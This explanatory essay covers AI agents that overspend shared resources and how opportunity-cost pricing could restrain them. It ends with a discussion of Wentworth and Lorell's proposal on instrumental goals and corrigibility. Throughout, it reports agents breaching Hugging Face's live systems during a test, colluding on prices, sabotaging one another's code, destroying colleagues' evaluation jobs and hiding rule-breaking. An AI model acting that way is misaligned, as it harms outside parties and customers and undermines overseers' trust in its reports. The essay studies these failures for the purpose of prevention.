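In July 2026, OpenAI agents working on a set of test problems broke into the live systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data. Chertoff Group's *Inside the OpenAI–Hugging Face Agentic Breach* describes this as the first publicly documented compromise of an outside company's live systems that no human initiated.

OpenAI's findings on the agents' persistence help explain where the effort went. Of the test's 898 problems, 198 (22%) had no successful attempt on record. Those 198 made up 93% of the problems the agents discussed. A never-solved problem was therefore about 47 times as likely to come up as one of the other 700, but this effort did not raise the score.

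The agents were in the same position as the repair agent with its free checks, except that only the unsolved problems could still add points. A person taking an exam would eventually decide that the last question was impossible and go home, because they have other uses for the evening. The agents' scoring gave them no such reason to stop, though a grader that gave credit for stopping would have.

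Persistence on problems like these has some value. The next attempt may solve an unsolved problem, and researchers would learn little from agents that tried only what was known to be possible. That justifies spending the agents' own computing time, up to a point, but not compromising the security of another company that was not part of the test and had no stake in the score.

In another of Anthropic's experiments, the outsiders were customers. Three to eight agents sold the same product, which each could buy at a wholesale price of 10, and each tried to maximise its own profit. In the simplest form of this setup, which economists call a Bertrand game, every buyer goes to the cheapest seller, so the sellers undercut one another until the price is close to what they paid. When the agents had a private channel, they began to collude almost at once and had explicitly agreed on minimum prices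 by the third round. Without any channel, they still matched one another's prices to the penny by reading the public listings.

The buyers in this game were simulated, so nobody lost money. The case still matters because the price-fixing agents got higher scores by charging more to buyers, whom their objective left out. A developer who judged the agents by profit would conclude that they were working well, and further training on profit would reinforce the behaviour. In the job queue, by contrast, the agents that ignored everyone else hurt themselves, so a developer would see from their results that something was wrong.

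### A missing cost, an unknown cost and a faulty loop

These cases have at least three causes. The agent may know about a cost but ignore it because its objective gives the cost no weight. The agent may not know about the cost, in which case it would overspend even if its objective gave the cost full weight. Or the agent's loop may be faulty, so that it continues when, given its objective and information, it should stop. These causes often occur together, but each needs a different repair.

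The price-fixing experiment is the clearest case of a missing cost. The agents could see that higher prices cost buyers money, but their instruction to maximise profit didn't count that cost. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's theorem about omitted features describes this kind of failure. A narrowly worded goal may also make it worse. When outside testers at Andon Labs told early versions of Mythos Preview to optimise only for a given goal in a competitive setting, the model acted more aggressively than Opus 4.6 or Sonnet 4.6.

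Most instructions don't mention costs because people expect the listener to take them into account. Anthropic's example is "buy me new shoes". A person who hears this knows that the shoes should fit, arrive reasonably soon and not cost a month's salary. An agent that takes the words literally might ignore all of this. JertLinc's request for an index was incomplete in the same way, presumably because it never occurred to the operator that anyone would need to be told not to rent 240 processors for it.

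The fight over the Python program started because each agent saw its work disappear and didn't know that a colleague with different instructions was responsible. Runs often improved once the agents worked this out. Many then apologised to one another in notes, removed their hostile code and asked a human to decide. But knowledge wasn't always enough. One Mythos Preview agent considered taking away the others' access, noted that this might harm real colleagues, and still weighed it against an endless fight that would make the system unusable.

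Cloud bills create a similar gap in knowledge. InfoQ reports that Amazon's cost data can lag up to 24 hours behind actual use. If the DN42 agent's objective had subtracted every dollar that appeared on the account, the account would still have shown a cost close to zero for most of the day that the agent ran, giving it no reason to stop. The agent could have calculated the cost from published prices, but only for machines it knew it was renting, and it had probably lost track of the duplicates.

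The accounting agent looks more like a faulty loop. Churchill disagrees, or at least emphasizes something else, arguing that the agent did what the company had built it to do and that nobody had told it what "too far" meant. Churchill is partly right, since a price on each call might have ended the run much sooner, but a price works only if the agent also learns from its failures.

Suppose that correcting the record was worth $1,000 and that each attempt cost $3.33. An agent that begins with no idea whether its attempts can work might use Laplace's rule of succession, a standard formula for estimating a chance from a short record. After *n* failures in a row, the rule puts the chance that the next attempt succeeds at 1/(*n* + 2). Another attempt is worthwhile as long as

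1,000/(*n* + 2) > 3.33

so the agent gives up after about 298 failures, having spent roughly $990. The real agent made about fifty times as many calls.

The agent gives up only because attempts cost money and it learns from its failures. If attempts are free, it never gives up, just as the repair agent never stops checking. If attempts cost $3.33 but the agent doesn't learn, it may still believe on its ten-thousandth attempt that it has a 1-in-10 chance. Each attempt then seems to be worth $100, so it never gives up either. Adding a price to the accounting agent's objective without changing the loop might therefore have changed nothing. A hard limit on calls would have worked in both cases, because it doesn't depend on what the agent believes.

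The lost evaluations at Anthropic are harder to classify. The model had warnings, so it had reason to know that other people's jobs were at risk, and it may have given those jobs too little weight. It may also have written a command that matched more jobs than it realised, an ordinary mistake that human administrators make too. Anthropic calls the action reckless, but it uses the word for cases in which a model appears to ignore common-sense or explicitly stated constraints, and generally doesn't mean it as a claim about the model's reasoning. If the cause was a careless command, a heavier penalty for killing other people's jobs would help only by making the model check more carefully before acting.

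### How often does this happen?

We can't estimate how often agents overspend from these incidents, because we don't know how many agents had comparable tasks and access. Nobody has counted the scans that a $5 server completed without trouble, for example. The cases that become public are also unusual. The DN42 story spread partly because it was funny, and Mandiant presumably chose its accounting case because it was dramatic. Anthropic's figure of 2.4 million requests comes from a single run of the job-queue experiment, and a typical run may have made fewer.

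Some surprising AI bills result from theft rather than from an agent misjudging the cost of its task. InfoQ pairs the DN42 scan with the case of a three-person agency that was charged $14,000 for one day's use of Claude models, when its normal monthly bill was $10 to $15. Thieves had stolen the agency's access keys and used them to run the models.

Anthropic's figures for Mythos Preview are somewhat more informative because they cover a defined period of use. The company began wide internal use on 24 February 2026, after a 24-hour review of the model's alignment, and published its findings on 7 April. It counted a few dozen significant incidents in internal use, nearly all with early versions. It does not say how many tasks the model carried out in that time, so we can't calculate a rate.

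Anthropic does give rates for a narrower problem, in which the model broke a rule and then tried to hide it. Early versions did this in fewer than 0.001% of interactions. Automated monitoring found clear examples in fewer than one in a million Claude Code transcripts, and none for the final version. These figures count concealment, which is rarer than damage, so they would include the lost evaluations only if the model had also tried to cover up the loss. Monitoring also misses any concealment it doesn't recognise.

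An agent can take destructive actions less often and still do more damage overall. Anthropic says Mythos Preview has a uniquely low rate of reckless or destructive actions, but that these actions tend to have more dramatic consequences than those of weaker models. It compares the model to an experienced mountain guide, who is more careful than a novice but takes clients up harder climbs. Suppose an older agent does $100 of damage in one task out of every 1,000, and a newer one does $2,000 of damage in one out of every 5,000. The newer agent does damage only a fifth as often, but it averages 40 cents of damage per task, compared with 10 cents for the older one.

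Anthropic's overall assessments seem to have moved in that direction. In the June system card for Mythos 5 and its more restricted version Fable 5, Anthropic (2026) rated the risk from misaligned behaviour as "very low". *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a reader's guide for security specialists, notes that the company's Risk Report two months later raised the rating for misalignment in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low". These ratings are judgements about serious harm, so they are weak evidence about everyday overspending such as a needless test run.

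Tests before release are a poor substitute for counts from real use. Anthropic admits that it didn't know how risky the early versions of Mythos Preview were when it first gave them to its staff. Its automated tests don't imitate long sessions on networked computers well, and the trouble occurred in those sessions. Experiments such as the fight over the Python program do give percentages, but the researchers designed the conflict into every run, so the percentages show how agents behave in a conflict but not how often conflicts occur.

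High spending isn't in itself a sign of failure. Anthropic gave 45 agents a shared forum and asked them to look for security flaws in 15 software projects. Running on Mythos Preview, they used 27 million tokens and found 266 flaws. Separate agents, each assigned its own part of the code, used 6.5 million tokens and found 21. About half of the forum group's finds were outside the areas assigned to the separate agents, and within those areas the two methods used about the same number of tokens per flaw. The forum group spent more tokens and found more flaws, and only someone who knows what a flaw is worth can say whether it spent too many.

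The public record probably also gives a misleading picture of who is harmed, because financial losses are easier to see. A supplier sends a bill, and an angry customer posts it online. Anthropic could report the lost evaluations only because it owned the server, employed the people affected and went looking for incidents. Most organisations don't review their agents' work that closely.

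## What is the right price for an outside resource?

In the repair example, the agent stopped after three checks because its objective subtracted $1 for each one. The $1 figure was arbitrary. To represent what other people lose, the charge should equal the opportunity cost of the cluster time, which depends on what other tasks could do with it. Economists call this a shadow price, the gain in total value from having one more unit of a scarce resource. A resource can have a shadow price even if nobody pays for it.

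### Two tasks and ten machine-hours

Suppose a company has ten machine-hours left on its cluster this afternoon and two tasks that could use them. Task A is worth 60 ln(1 + *x*) dollars if it gets *x* hours, and task B is worth 40 ln(1 + *y*) dollars if it gets *y*, where ln is the natural logarithm. Both tasks have diminishing returns. For example, A's first hour adds $41.59 and its tenth adds $5.72.

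The company wants the largest total value, so its problem is to

maximise 60 ln(1 + *x*) + 40 ln(1 + *y*), subject to *x* + *y* ≤ 10.

A standard method, named after the mathematician Joseph-Louis Lagrange, moves the limit into the objective. It subtracts a charge of λ dollars for each hour used beyond ten and adds the same amount for each hour left over:

*L* = 60 ln(1 + *x*) + 40 ln(1 + *y*) − λ(*x* + *y* − 10)

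The number λ is the Lagrange multiplier. At the best allocation, a small change in *x* or *y* can't raise *L*, so both derivatives are zero:

60/(1 + *x*) = λ and 40/(1 + *y*) = λ

The left side of each equation is the task's marginal value, the rate at which extra time adds value. Each task should stop where its marginal value equals the multiplier. If the marginal values differed, the company could gain by moving a few minutes from the task with the lower marginal value to the one with the higher.

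To find λ, rewrite the equations as 1 + *x* = 60/λ and 1 + *y* = 40/λ and add them. This gives 12 = 100/λ, so λ is about 8.33. A gets 6.2 hours, B gets 3.8, and the total value is about $181. The multiplier λ is also the shadow price of cluster time, so a little more time would add value at a rate of $8.33 an hour. A whole eleventh hour would add $8.00, because its later minutes are worth slightly less than its first.

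If A's agent ignores B, it takes all ten hours and the total falls to about $144. A gains $5.72 from the tenth hour, which would have been worth $27.73 to B as its first.

Now suppose the company charges A $8.33 an hour. A's objective becomes 60 ln(1 + *x*) − 8.33*x*, which is highest at 6.2 hours. A's agent stops there without knowing that B exists, and would do the same if there were a hundred other tasks, because each agent needs to know only its own task's value and the price. A task whose first minutes are worth less than their price should get no time.

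But the price has to be roughly right. Returns diminish more slowly here than in the repair example, so a wrong price does more damage. At half the right price, A's agent would ask for 13.4 hours and B's for 8.6, and if A's agent asked first, it would take all ten. At double the right price, the two tasks would use four hours and leave six idle, for a total of $112. The company could correct both errors by raising the price when agents ask for more hours than are available and lowering it when hours go unused. It wouldn't need to know what either task is worth.

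Equal shares would also work well in this example, since five hours each gives a total of $179, only $2 below the best. But if B were worth a tenth as much, the company should give A all ten hours, for a total of $144, while an equal split would yield only $115. Pricing is most useful when tasks differ greatly in value and no single person can compare them.

### Prices and allocations

Suppose the company could also trade machine-hours with outsiders. If the outside price were $5 an hour, it would rent eight more hours, run A for eleven hours and B for seven, and end up with $192 after paying the rent. If the price were $12, it would sell 3.7 of its own hours and end up with $189. The company can always refuse to trade, so it never ends up with less than $181. At $8.33 it has no reason to rent or sell and ends up with $181.

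The company can therefore solve its problem by searching either for the allocation with the highest total or for the price at which being able to trade is worth least. Mathematicians call the second problem the *dual* of the first. With diminishing returns, both give the same total, and the price from the second supports the allocation from the first.

This extends to several resources, each with its own price. A reader's comment on *Instrumental Goals Are A Different And Friendlier Kind Of Thing*, an online essay about subgoals, describes the general result that the dual of a resource allocation problem is a problem of valuing the resources, and its solution is a list of prices. An agent could use such prices in an imaginary market inside its own planning. The commenter assumes that more of a good is never worse, and that what one party wants doesn't depend on what others have.

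### The price and the invoice

The right price can be very different from what the supplier bills. Suppose a company pays $2 an hour for a machine under a yearly contract. When the machine is idle, an hour on it has a shadow price close to zero, so charging the agent $2 would discourage useful work and save almost nothing.

The opposite error is more dangerous. Suppose an agent sends a one-cent request to an online service, and it is the last request the company's rate limit allows that minute. An urgent payment then has to wait, which costs the company $50. An agent that minimised its bill would treat the request as almost free, because the invoice shows only one cent.

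The invoice price is a good guide when the company can buy more of the resource at that price whenever it likes. If extra hours are always available for $5, the company should charge a task no more than $5 for one, and the shadow price falls to $5. This is nearly true of ordinary cloud machines, but not of a cluster the company owns or the attention of the one engineer who understands the billing system.

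A proportional share of a bill can differ from the opportunity cost. Another comment on *Instrumental Goals Are A Different And Friendlier Kind Of Thing* recommends charging 0.1% of a warehouse's upkeep for a couch that takes up 0.1% of its floor, and claims that firms that do this make far better decisions. This may well be better than charging nothing, but the opportunity cost of the space depends on how full the warehouse is. If it is half empty, the couch displaces nothing and its space is nearly free. If it is full, the space costs whatever the company would gain by using it to store a delivery waiting outside.

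### Using the same price for every decision

Agents working for the same principal should also face the same price for the same resource. *Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities* (Yudkowsky, 2017) illustrates this with a hospital administrator from a psychology experiment published in 2000. He can spend $1 million on a liver transplant for a five-year-old or on other hospital needs. Most participants were angry that he would even consider the question.

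In Yudkowsky's example, Robert has $100 million and a list of options. A transplant saves one life for $1 million, a dialysis machine saves three for $100,000, and training nurses to insert lines hygienically saves an expected 100 for $10,000. Robert cares only about the number of lives saved. If he buys the transplant but not the dialysis machine, switching the two would save two more lives and leave him with an extra $900,000. To rule out every such swap, he has to act as if a life had one consistent price, for example by taking every option below $500,000 a life and refusing every more expensive one.

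Robert doesn't need to think about that price or value money for its own sake. Each dollar matters because of the lives it could save elsewhere. More than one price may fit his choices. If no option costs between $500,000 and $600,000 a life, his choices fit $510,000 and $590,000 equally well.

Relative prices also have to be consistent. In another of Yudkowsky's examples, Alice starts with eight apples and one orange. She trades the eight apples for two oranges, then one orange for two apples and another for three. She ends with five apples and one orange, three apples fewer than if she hadn't traded. An agent makes the same mistake if it uses an hour of cluster time in the morning to save $1 of tokens, then spends $20 on tokens in the afternoon to save an hour of cluster time. Overall, it uses the same amount of cluster time and spends $19 more.

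Yudkowsky uses these cases to introduce the broader claim that an agent whose choices don't fit any consistent utilities and probabilities must be following a strategy that some other strategy beats. *there are no coherence theorems* collects statements of this claim and disputes it. The hospital argument doesn't depend on that claim, because it assumes from the start that Robert has a single measure to maximise. A company may not have one. If two departments disagree about how much a faster release is worth compared with a safer one, they have to settle that before they can calculate a common price.

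Current models may not divide a shared budget well by themselves. *Thinking Hard, Not Smart* (Fan, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) gave seven reasoning models exams of 5, 10 or 20 maths questions. Each question was labelled with its point value, and all the questions in an exam shared one budget of reasoning tokens. This is the machine-hours problem with tokens in place of hours. A model that divided the budget well would start with the questions offering the most points per token and give up on those that no longer seemed worth the effort.

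The models mostly worked through the questions in the order given, with a correlation of 0.68 between a question's place in the exam and when the model worked on it. The correlation between a question's points and the tokens spent on it was 0.00 in exams with 5 questions, 0.04 with 10 and 0.11 with 20. Fan and colleagues also ran each question separately with a large budget to estimate how many points per token it offered each model. In one set of ten-question exams, the questions a model worked on overlapped by 59% with those offering it the most points per token, the same as chance would produce. The models spent about a third of their tokens on questions they got wrong even with the large budget.

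Telling the models to plan their spending helped them reach more questions but didn't lead them to prioritize the valuable ones. On exams with 20 questions, every model scored lower, by 5 points on average, with a shared token budget than with an equal, separate budget for each question. On exams with 5 questions, scores were slightly higher with the shared budget. The two strongest models scored 16 to 19 points lower when the hard questions came first and were worth the fewest points than when the easy, valuable ones came first.

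All seven models came from the DeepSeek and Qwen families, so more capable models may do better. The exams also had no price per token, so the models had to work out what a token was worth. Still, if a company puts several tasks into one session and trusts the model to divide the budget, the first task may get most of it.

### Charging for time

Every task takes some of the agent's time. If the agent has a long queue of tasks, the opportunity cost of an hour is what it would normally earn in that hour. Average-reward reinforcement learning, which trains agents to earn as much reward as possible per unit of time over an endless run, includes this opportunity cost in the value of every action.

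Saha, Deb and colleagues (2026), in *Non-asymptotic Convergence of Average-reward Q-learning with Options*, study agents that choose among "options", courses of action that last several steps. The value of choosing action *a* in situation *s* satisfies

*Q*(*s*, *a*) = *r*(*s*, *a*) − ρ ℓ(*s*, *a*) + Σ *p*(*s*′ | *s*, *a*) max *Q*(*s*′, *a*′)

Here *r* is the expected reward from the action, ℓ its expected duration and ρ the best average reward per unit of time. The last term is the expected value of the situations the action may lead to, assuming the agent chooses well from there. The middle term is the cost of the time the action takes, and ρ works like λ. If the agent can average $20 an hour, a three-hour task uses $60 worth of time. The agent should accept the task only if it pays more than that or leaves the agent in a better position.

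The agent can learn ρ from experience. Saha and colleagues first proved how quickly this kind of learning converges when actions have different durations. After *k* rounds of updates, the average squared error is proportional to 1/*k*, ignoring logarithmic factors.

*A Harmonic Mean Formulation of Average Reward Reinforcement Learning in SMDPs* (2026) calls estimating the rate the key to learning in such settings, but the rate is easy to miscalculate. Suppose an agent earns $10 from a one-hour task and $9 from a nine-hour task. The average of the two hourly rates, $10 and $1, is $5.50, but the agent has earned $19 in ten hours, or $1.90 an hour. An agent that priced its time at $5.50 an hour would turn down worthwhile work that paid between $1.90 and $5.50 an hour.

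A long task also changes the rate used to price it. In *The value of initiating a pursuit in temporal decision-making*, Sutlief, Walters and colleagues (2025) give the example of a task that pays 4 units over 4 hours (the time unit is arbitrary). Between such tasks, the agent earns 0.7 units in 3 hours. If it always accepts the task, it earns 4.7 units every 7 hours, or about 0.67 an hour. At that rate, the task's 4 hours are worth 2.69 units, so its net value is 1.31.

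A designer might instead use the rate the agent would earn without the task, 0.7/3 or about 0.23 an hour. The cost of time is then 0.93 and the net value is 3.07. Both rates lead to the right decision on whether to accept the task, because either one gives a net value above zero exactly when the task pays better per hour than everything else. But they give different values for the task, so an agent that used the lower rate would turn down an immediate payment of 2 units to do the task, although taking the payment would leave it better off over time. The error is small for a ten-minute task and large for one that fills most of the day.

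The same charge can tell an agent when to stop a task it has already started. In 1976 the ecologist Eric Charnov studied animals that feed in one patch until food becomes scarce and then travel to another. *A random walk on Area Restricted Search* (2020) gives a short derivation of his result, the marginal value theorem. If travel takes *t*_b and an animal gains *g*(*t*) by staying for time *t*, its overall rate is

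*R*(*t*) = *g*(*t*)/(*t*_b + *t*)

Setting the derivative of *R* to zero gives *g*′(*t*) = *R*(*t*). The animal should leave when the patch's current rate of yield has fallen to the animal's average rate, including travel time.

A coding agent with a queue of faulty programs is in a similar position. Suppose each program takes an hour to set up, and *t* hours of work on it are then worth 60 ln(1 + *t*) dollars. The agent should move on after about 1.7 hours of work, when the value it is adding falls to $22 an hour, its average with set-up time included. If set-up takes three hours, it should stay for about 3.3 hours, because starting the next program takes longer. If no other program is waiting, the agent's time has no alternative use, so it has no reason to stop under this rule.

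An agent can apply the rule one step at a time. *Disentangling the roles of dopamine and noradrenaline in the exploration-exploitation tradeoff* uses it to analyse how people pick apples in a simulated orchard. A picker should leave a tree when the next harvest is worth less than the orchard's average rate multiplied by the time a harvest takes. If the last harvest gave 8 apples and each gives 90% of the one before, the next should give 7.2. If a harvest takes three seconds and the orchard averages 2.5 apples a second, those three seconds are worth 7.5 apples, so the picker should leave.

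*World Models Unlock Optimal Foraging Strategies in Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2025) found that agents that learned an internal model of their surroundings came fairly close to Charnov's rule but tended to stay in a patch too long. The theorem assumes complete knowledge, but these agents could see only part of their surroundings, so they may have had good reason to be unsure what they would find elsewhere.

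### Charging for thought

Thinking uses time and tokens, so it should also face a price. In 1991 the computer scientists Stuart Russell and Eric Wefald proposed that an agent choose its computations by comparing their benefits and costs, as it would with any other action. *Rational Metareasoning for Large Language Models* (2024) applies their idea to language models. For a computation *c* and the agent's current beliefs *b*, the value of computation is

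VOC(*c*, *b*) = E[max *U*(*a* | *b*′)] − max *U*(*a* | *b*) − cost(*c*)

Here *b*′ is the agent's beliefs after the computation, and *U* is the expected utility of an action *a* under given beliefs. The first two terms measure how much the computation is expected to improve the decision. The agent performs the computation with the highest value, and if none is above zero, it stops computing and acts.

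Suppose the repair agent has two candidate patches and can deliver only one. Patch X has a 70% chance of working and patch Y, independently, a 60% chance. A working patch is worth $1,000. Without testing, the agent should deliver X, for an expected $700. A full test of X would show whether it works. If X fails the test, the agent can deliver Y instead, which still has a 60% chance of working. The test therefore raises the expected value to 0.7 × $1,000 + 0.3 × $600 = $880, a gain of $180.

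If the test takes two machine-hours at $8.33 each, it costs about $17 and is clearly worthwhile. If the cluster is so busy that an hour costs $100, the test costs $200 and the agent should deliver X untested. Once X has passed, testing Y can't improve the decision, so it would be a net loss at any price.

*Reasoning About Beliefs and Actions Under Computational Resource Constraints* (2013), a reissue of a 1987 paper by Eric Horvitz, similarly divides the value of a computation into two parts. One comes from better information and the other from the drawbacks of getting it, such as harm to a patient whose doctor waits for a computer's recommendation. That harm depends on the patient's condition as well as on the computer, so the right charge can be very different for two identical computations.

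Deciding whether to think also takes thought. *Computing the Value of Computation for Planning* (2018) warns that, with a good reasoner, calculating the value of computations perfectly will often do worse than not calculating it at all, because the reasoner reaches the same answer after more computation. A moderate amount of calculation can do better than either extreme. A common shortcut is to consider only whether the next computation would be worthwhile if the agent acted immediately afterwards. This can make an agent stop too soon. If it has to read two log files to find a fault, and neither is informative without the other, reading the first appears useless, so the agent never opens it.

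Russell and Subramanian (1995), in *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents*, suggest judging the agent's whole program instead of each thought. The best program is the one that performs best on the available machine across the tasks it will face, counting the time it spends deciding what to think about. For the repair agent, the designer could compare a few simple rules, such as "run at most three tests", over many past repairs and use the best one. The agent would then never have to calculate the value of a test.

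The cost term needs more care when agents use tools. *Learning to select computations* (2017) assumes, as work on this subject usually does, that computations have no effects outside the agent. That is reasonable for private reasoning, but the repair agent does part of its thinking by running tests on a cluster that other teams need. An objective that counts only tokens would treat a test run the same as thirty tokens of reasoning and ignore its use of the cluster. *Correct Answers, Closed Gates* (2026), which uses the value of computation in designing agents that operate computer screens, counts the time taken by reasoning, tool use, gathering evidence and checking results. It also distinguishes a tool call from an interaction that actually takes place.

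### Where one price is not enough

A shadow price measures the value of a small amount of a resource, so it can understate the cost of a large use. Suppose a third task, worth $37, needs four of the company's ten machine-hours. At $8.33 an hour, those hours cost $33.33, so the task looks worthwhile. But taking them reduces the combined value of A and B by $40.55, even if the remaining six hours are divided as well as possible, so the company ends up $3.55 worse off. The price per hour should rise with the size of the request, but to work out how fast, the company has to know what A and B are worth, which it didn't need to know when it used a single price.

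Jobs that must run whole or not at all cause a different problem, because sometimes no single price leads to the best plan. Suppose the company has ten hours and three such jobs. One takes six hours and is worth $66, or $11 an hour. The other two take five hours each and are worth $50 each, or $10 an hour. The best plan is to run the two five-hour jobs, for $100. At a price of $10 an hour or less, all three jobs are worth at least what they would be charged, but together they need sixteen hours. Between $10 and $11, only the six-hour job runs, and the company gets $66.

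*Generalized Lagrange Multiplier Method for Solving Problems of Optimum Allocation of Resources* (Everett, 1963) showed that multipliers can work even when the objective isn't a smooth curve. The method may not find a solution, but Everett called it "fail-safe" because any solution it does find is a true one. At $10.50 an hour, it finds the six-hour job, which is the best use of six hours, but the company has ten hours. *A Note on the "Fail-Safe" Properties of the "Generalized Lagrange Multiplier Method"*, a letter published in 1965, objected that in some simple cases without diminishing returns, the problem at each price is trivial to solve, but there is no apparent way to combine the answers into even a rough solution.

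Yudkowsky's hospital example has the same problem. An option that saves 100,000 lives for $200 million costs only $2,000 a life, but Robert can't buy it with $100 million. Yudkowsky therefore limits the conclusion to options that are small compared with the budget. Tokens and minutes usually meet that condition, but a test run that needs the whole cluster for an hour does not.

A price can also fail when the value of a resource depends on who else has it. Suppose two teams each own half of a program and can test it only if both book the cluster for the same hour. A joint test is worth $50 to each team, and a booking costs each team $20. If both book, each gains $30 and has no reason to cancel. If neither books, neither has a reason to start, because a team that books alone loses $20. Both outcomes are stable at the same price, so the teams need to talk to reach the better one. A comment on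 *Instrumental Goals Are A Different And Friendlier Kind Of Thing* describes a case with no stable price. A rich buyer wants a handbag only while it is exclusive, and a poorer buyer wants it only while the rich one carries it, so demand never settles.

Irreversible losses are even harder to price, because charging by the hour assumes that things eventually return to normal. Sutlief and colleagues consider only worlds in which the agent always returns to where it was. Saha and colleagues make a related assumption, which guarantees that the long-run reward rate doesn't depend on where the agent starts. An action that permanently damages something breaks this assumption. If the repair agent deletes the only copy of the company's test data to free some disk space, every later repair may earn $2 an hour less. Over an endless run, no one-off charge would be large enough to cover that loss. Over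 a year of 2,000 working hours, the loss is $4,000. A price per gigabyte of disk space wouldn't include any of it, because the only copy of a file takes up no more room than a duplicate.

Prices also go out of date. If the cluster is idle at noon and has a queue by four, a price based on the daily average will be too high at noon and too low at four. An agent may then leave machines idle over lunch and run its least useful tests in the busiest hour. Puelma Touzel, Cisek and Lajoie (2022), in *Performance-gated deliberation*, study this problem in animals, whose time is worth more when food is plentiful. They propose that an animal stops deliberating once the value of the time it has spent reaches the reward it might miss by deciding now.

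To test this rule, Puelma Touzel and colleagues simulated an animal feeding on berries and then shuffled the patches, as a forest fire might. A standard learner that had stored a value for each patch could fall back to its starting level. The simpler rule was unaffected because it compared current costs directly. Because they had designed the task so that their rule was optimal, the result is better evidence that stored values are risky than that the rule works well in general.

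Averaging recent rewards over a chosen period keeps the price of time current. A shorter period makes the price respond faster to changes but also makes it noisier. For the cluster, a ten-minute average might jump because one large job happened to finish, while a week-long average would hardly move when the four o'clock queue formed. The company could post the queue length alongside the price, so that an agent could see how many jobs were waiting before it started an hour-long test.

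## Would an agent with wider goals economise without being told?

So far, a company or a designer has had to set the prices and keep them current. An agent that cared about the other uses of the cluster might not need them. It would leave machine-hours for the other teams, just as a cook who needs eggs for dinner doesn't use them all at lunch.

Alignment researchers John Wentworth and David Lorell made a similar argument in January 2025 in *Instrumental Goals Are A Different And Friendlier Kind Of Thing*, the essay whose comments include the warehouse couch and handbag examples. They start by distinguishing terminal goals, which an agent pursues for their own sake, from instrumental goals, which it pursues because they help with something else.

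### Two ways to bake a cake

Suppose someone wants to bake a chocolate cake and cares about nothing else. If the oven melts ten minutes after the cake is done, or the leftover milk ends up on the floor, this person has lost nothing. Now suppose the cook has no cocoa powder and has to go out and buy some before baking. A melted oven would matter, because the cocoa is useless without one. The cook will take care not to wreck the kitchen in the rush to the shop, even though protecting the oven is not part of buying cocoa.

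Wentworth and Lorell generalise from this. Their argument runs roughly as follows:

1. An agent pursues an instrumental goal only because it helps with some larger goal.
2. The larger goal has other needs too, and some of them draw on the same resources.
3. The agent often can't tell in advance which resources those needs will call for.
4. So an agent pursuing an instrumental goal has reason to spare anything the larger goal might need, even if nobody has told it to.

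The restaurant example illustrates the third premise. A chef bakes the same cake for a customer, but ultimately wants the restaurant to do well for years. Nobody knows what tomorrow's customers will order, so the chef avoids wasting ingredients or ruining tools that future dishes might need. Other chefs are working at the same time, so this one also puts the eggs back where the others will look for them. Clean plates, counter space and money are useful for almost every dish. A chef who cared only about the cake might grab them all at the start, but this chef leaves them for the others and wipes down a counter when nobody else is better placed to do it.

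The chef has to estimate opportunity costs without being given prices. Suppose three extra eggs would make the cake slightly richer, which is worth $2 to the restaurant. If the chef uses them, there is a 30% chance that the kitchen will run short tomorrow and lose a $20 order. That is an expected loss of $6, so the chef leaves the eggs in the fridge. Wanting the restaurant to succeed gives the chef a reason to find out roughly how often the kitchen runs out, but the chef still needs that information to make this choice.

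The repair agent with its pass-or-fail score is like the cook who cares only about the cake, since nothing after 5 pm counts. If it wanted the repair for the company's sake and knew how quickly the other teams' losses grew, it would stop after two checks. Wider goals would have helped less with the agent that scanned DN42, because it could have wanted to save its operator's money and still not known that its duplicate machines were running.

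### Instrumental goals all the way up

The chef's restraint covers only the restaurant. Wentworth and Lorell admit that this chef might be happy to ruin the day of a taxi driver in another city. Their next step is meant to protect the taxi driver too.

Many different goals need the same few things. If plates, counter space and money were the only things nearly everyone in the building needed, a chef who never reduced anyone's access to them would rarely hinder anyone, whatever their goals. Wentworth and Lorell therefore suggest building an agent with no terminal goals. Even its highest goals would have the same limits as a subgoal, and those limits would protect whatever is useful for most goals in the wider world.

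Wentworth and Lorell expect such an agent to be *corrigible*, in the AI safety sense of letting people correct it or shut it down. They also expect it to make its actions predictable and easy to ask about, as the chef does by telling colleagues where the eggs are. An agent that only tried to have little effect on the world would have no particular reason to do that. The proposal is still a sketch. They want to work out what limits a subgoal carries in one class of optimisation problems, then check whether similar limits appear in other classes. They also suggest training a system to solve problems alongside many copies of itself and seeing what happens.

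It is hard to say what an agent with only instrumental goals would be trying to achieve, and one commenter found the idea too vague to judge. Another drew each goal as a point with an arrow to the goal it serves. A terminal goal has no outgoing arrow, so an agent with no terminal goal must have goals that run in a circle. For example, the repair agent could want free machines in order to run tests, and want to run tests in order to free machines, without ever producing anything the developer asked for. A third commenter conceded that designers would still have to specify some top-level goal, but hoped they could be much less precise about it.

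### Strangers, stockpiles and opponents

The longest exchange under the essay began when a commenter pointed out that the chefs all work towards the same end. Agents that know they share an end will want to coordinate anyway, so the chefs' goodwill may have little to do with whether baking is a means or an end. The commenter predicted that an agent with only generally useful goals would turn the universe into batteries, computers and robots, then learn to guard them from people. The commenter also questioned whether such an agent would let a stranger spend its money.

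One of the authors replied that the objection treated subgoals as separate agents, whereas they see each subgoal as an optimisation problem with constraints that protect the other subgoals. They hope that roughly the same constraints will appear whatever the terminal goal is. The agent might still build batteries and robots on a large scale, but only in ways that didn't obstruct other plans and that left the batteries available for them. The commenter agreed that this was a neat idea and different from the one they had attacked.

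I don't think the reply fully answers the question about the money, because it describes what the limits would protect but doesn't explain why an agent would respect them for someone whose success doesn't matter to it. Another commenter remembered a camping trip when a friend played loud dance music in the middle of the night. The others saw no harm in it because nobody else was within hundreds of metres, but the commenter was thinking of the squirrels and pigeons asleep in the trees. They could all have agreed not to obstruct anyone's plans and still disagreed about the music, because they disagreed about whose plans counted. Someone replied that the rules that keep a kitchen working for chefs do little to keep it liveable for cockroaches.

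The prediction about batteries and robots also assumes that most goals lead to stockpiling. Thorstad argues that no leading defence of instrumental convergence establishes a version strong enough to support the fear that AI will disempower humanity by seeking power. If Thorstad is right, the prediction is much weaker, but so is Wentworth and Lorell's remedy, because it protects strangers only to the extent that their goals depend on the same things as everyone else's.

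The commenter who raised the batteries also thought that constraints tend to be either brittle or crippling. For example, a strict rule that every action must be reversible would stop the repair agent from sending an email or using a minute of cluster time, because it can't undo either. If the rule exempts small actions, the agent can do a lot of damage in small steps. The commenter would rather give the agent a rough sense of how reversible its actions normally are and have it check with its principal before doing anything less reversible. But an agent of the kind Wentworth and Lorell describe may have no principal to ask.

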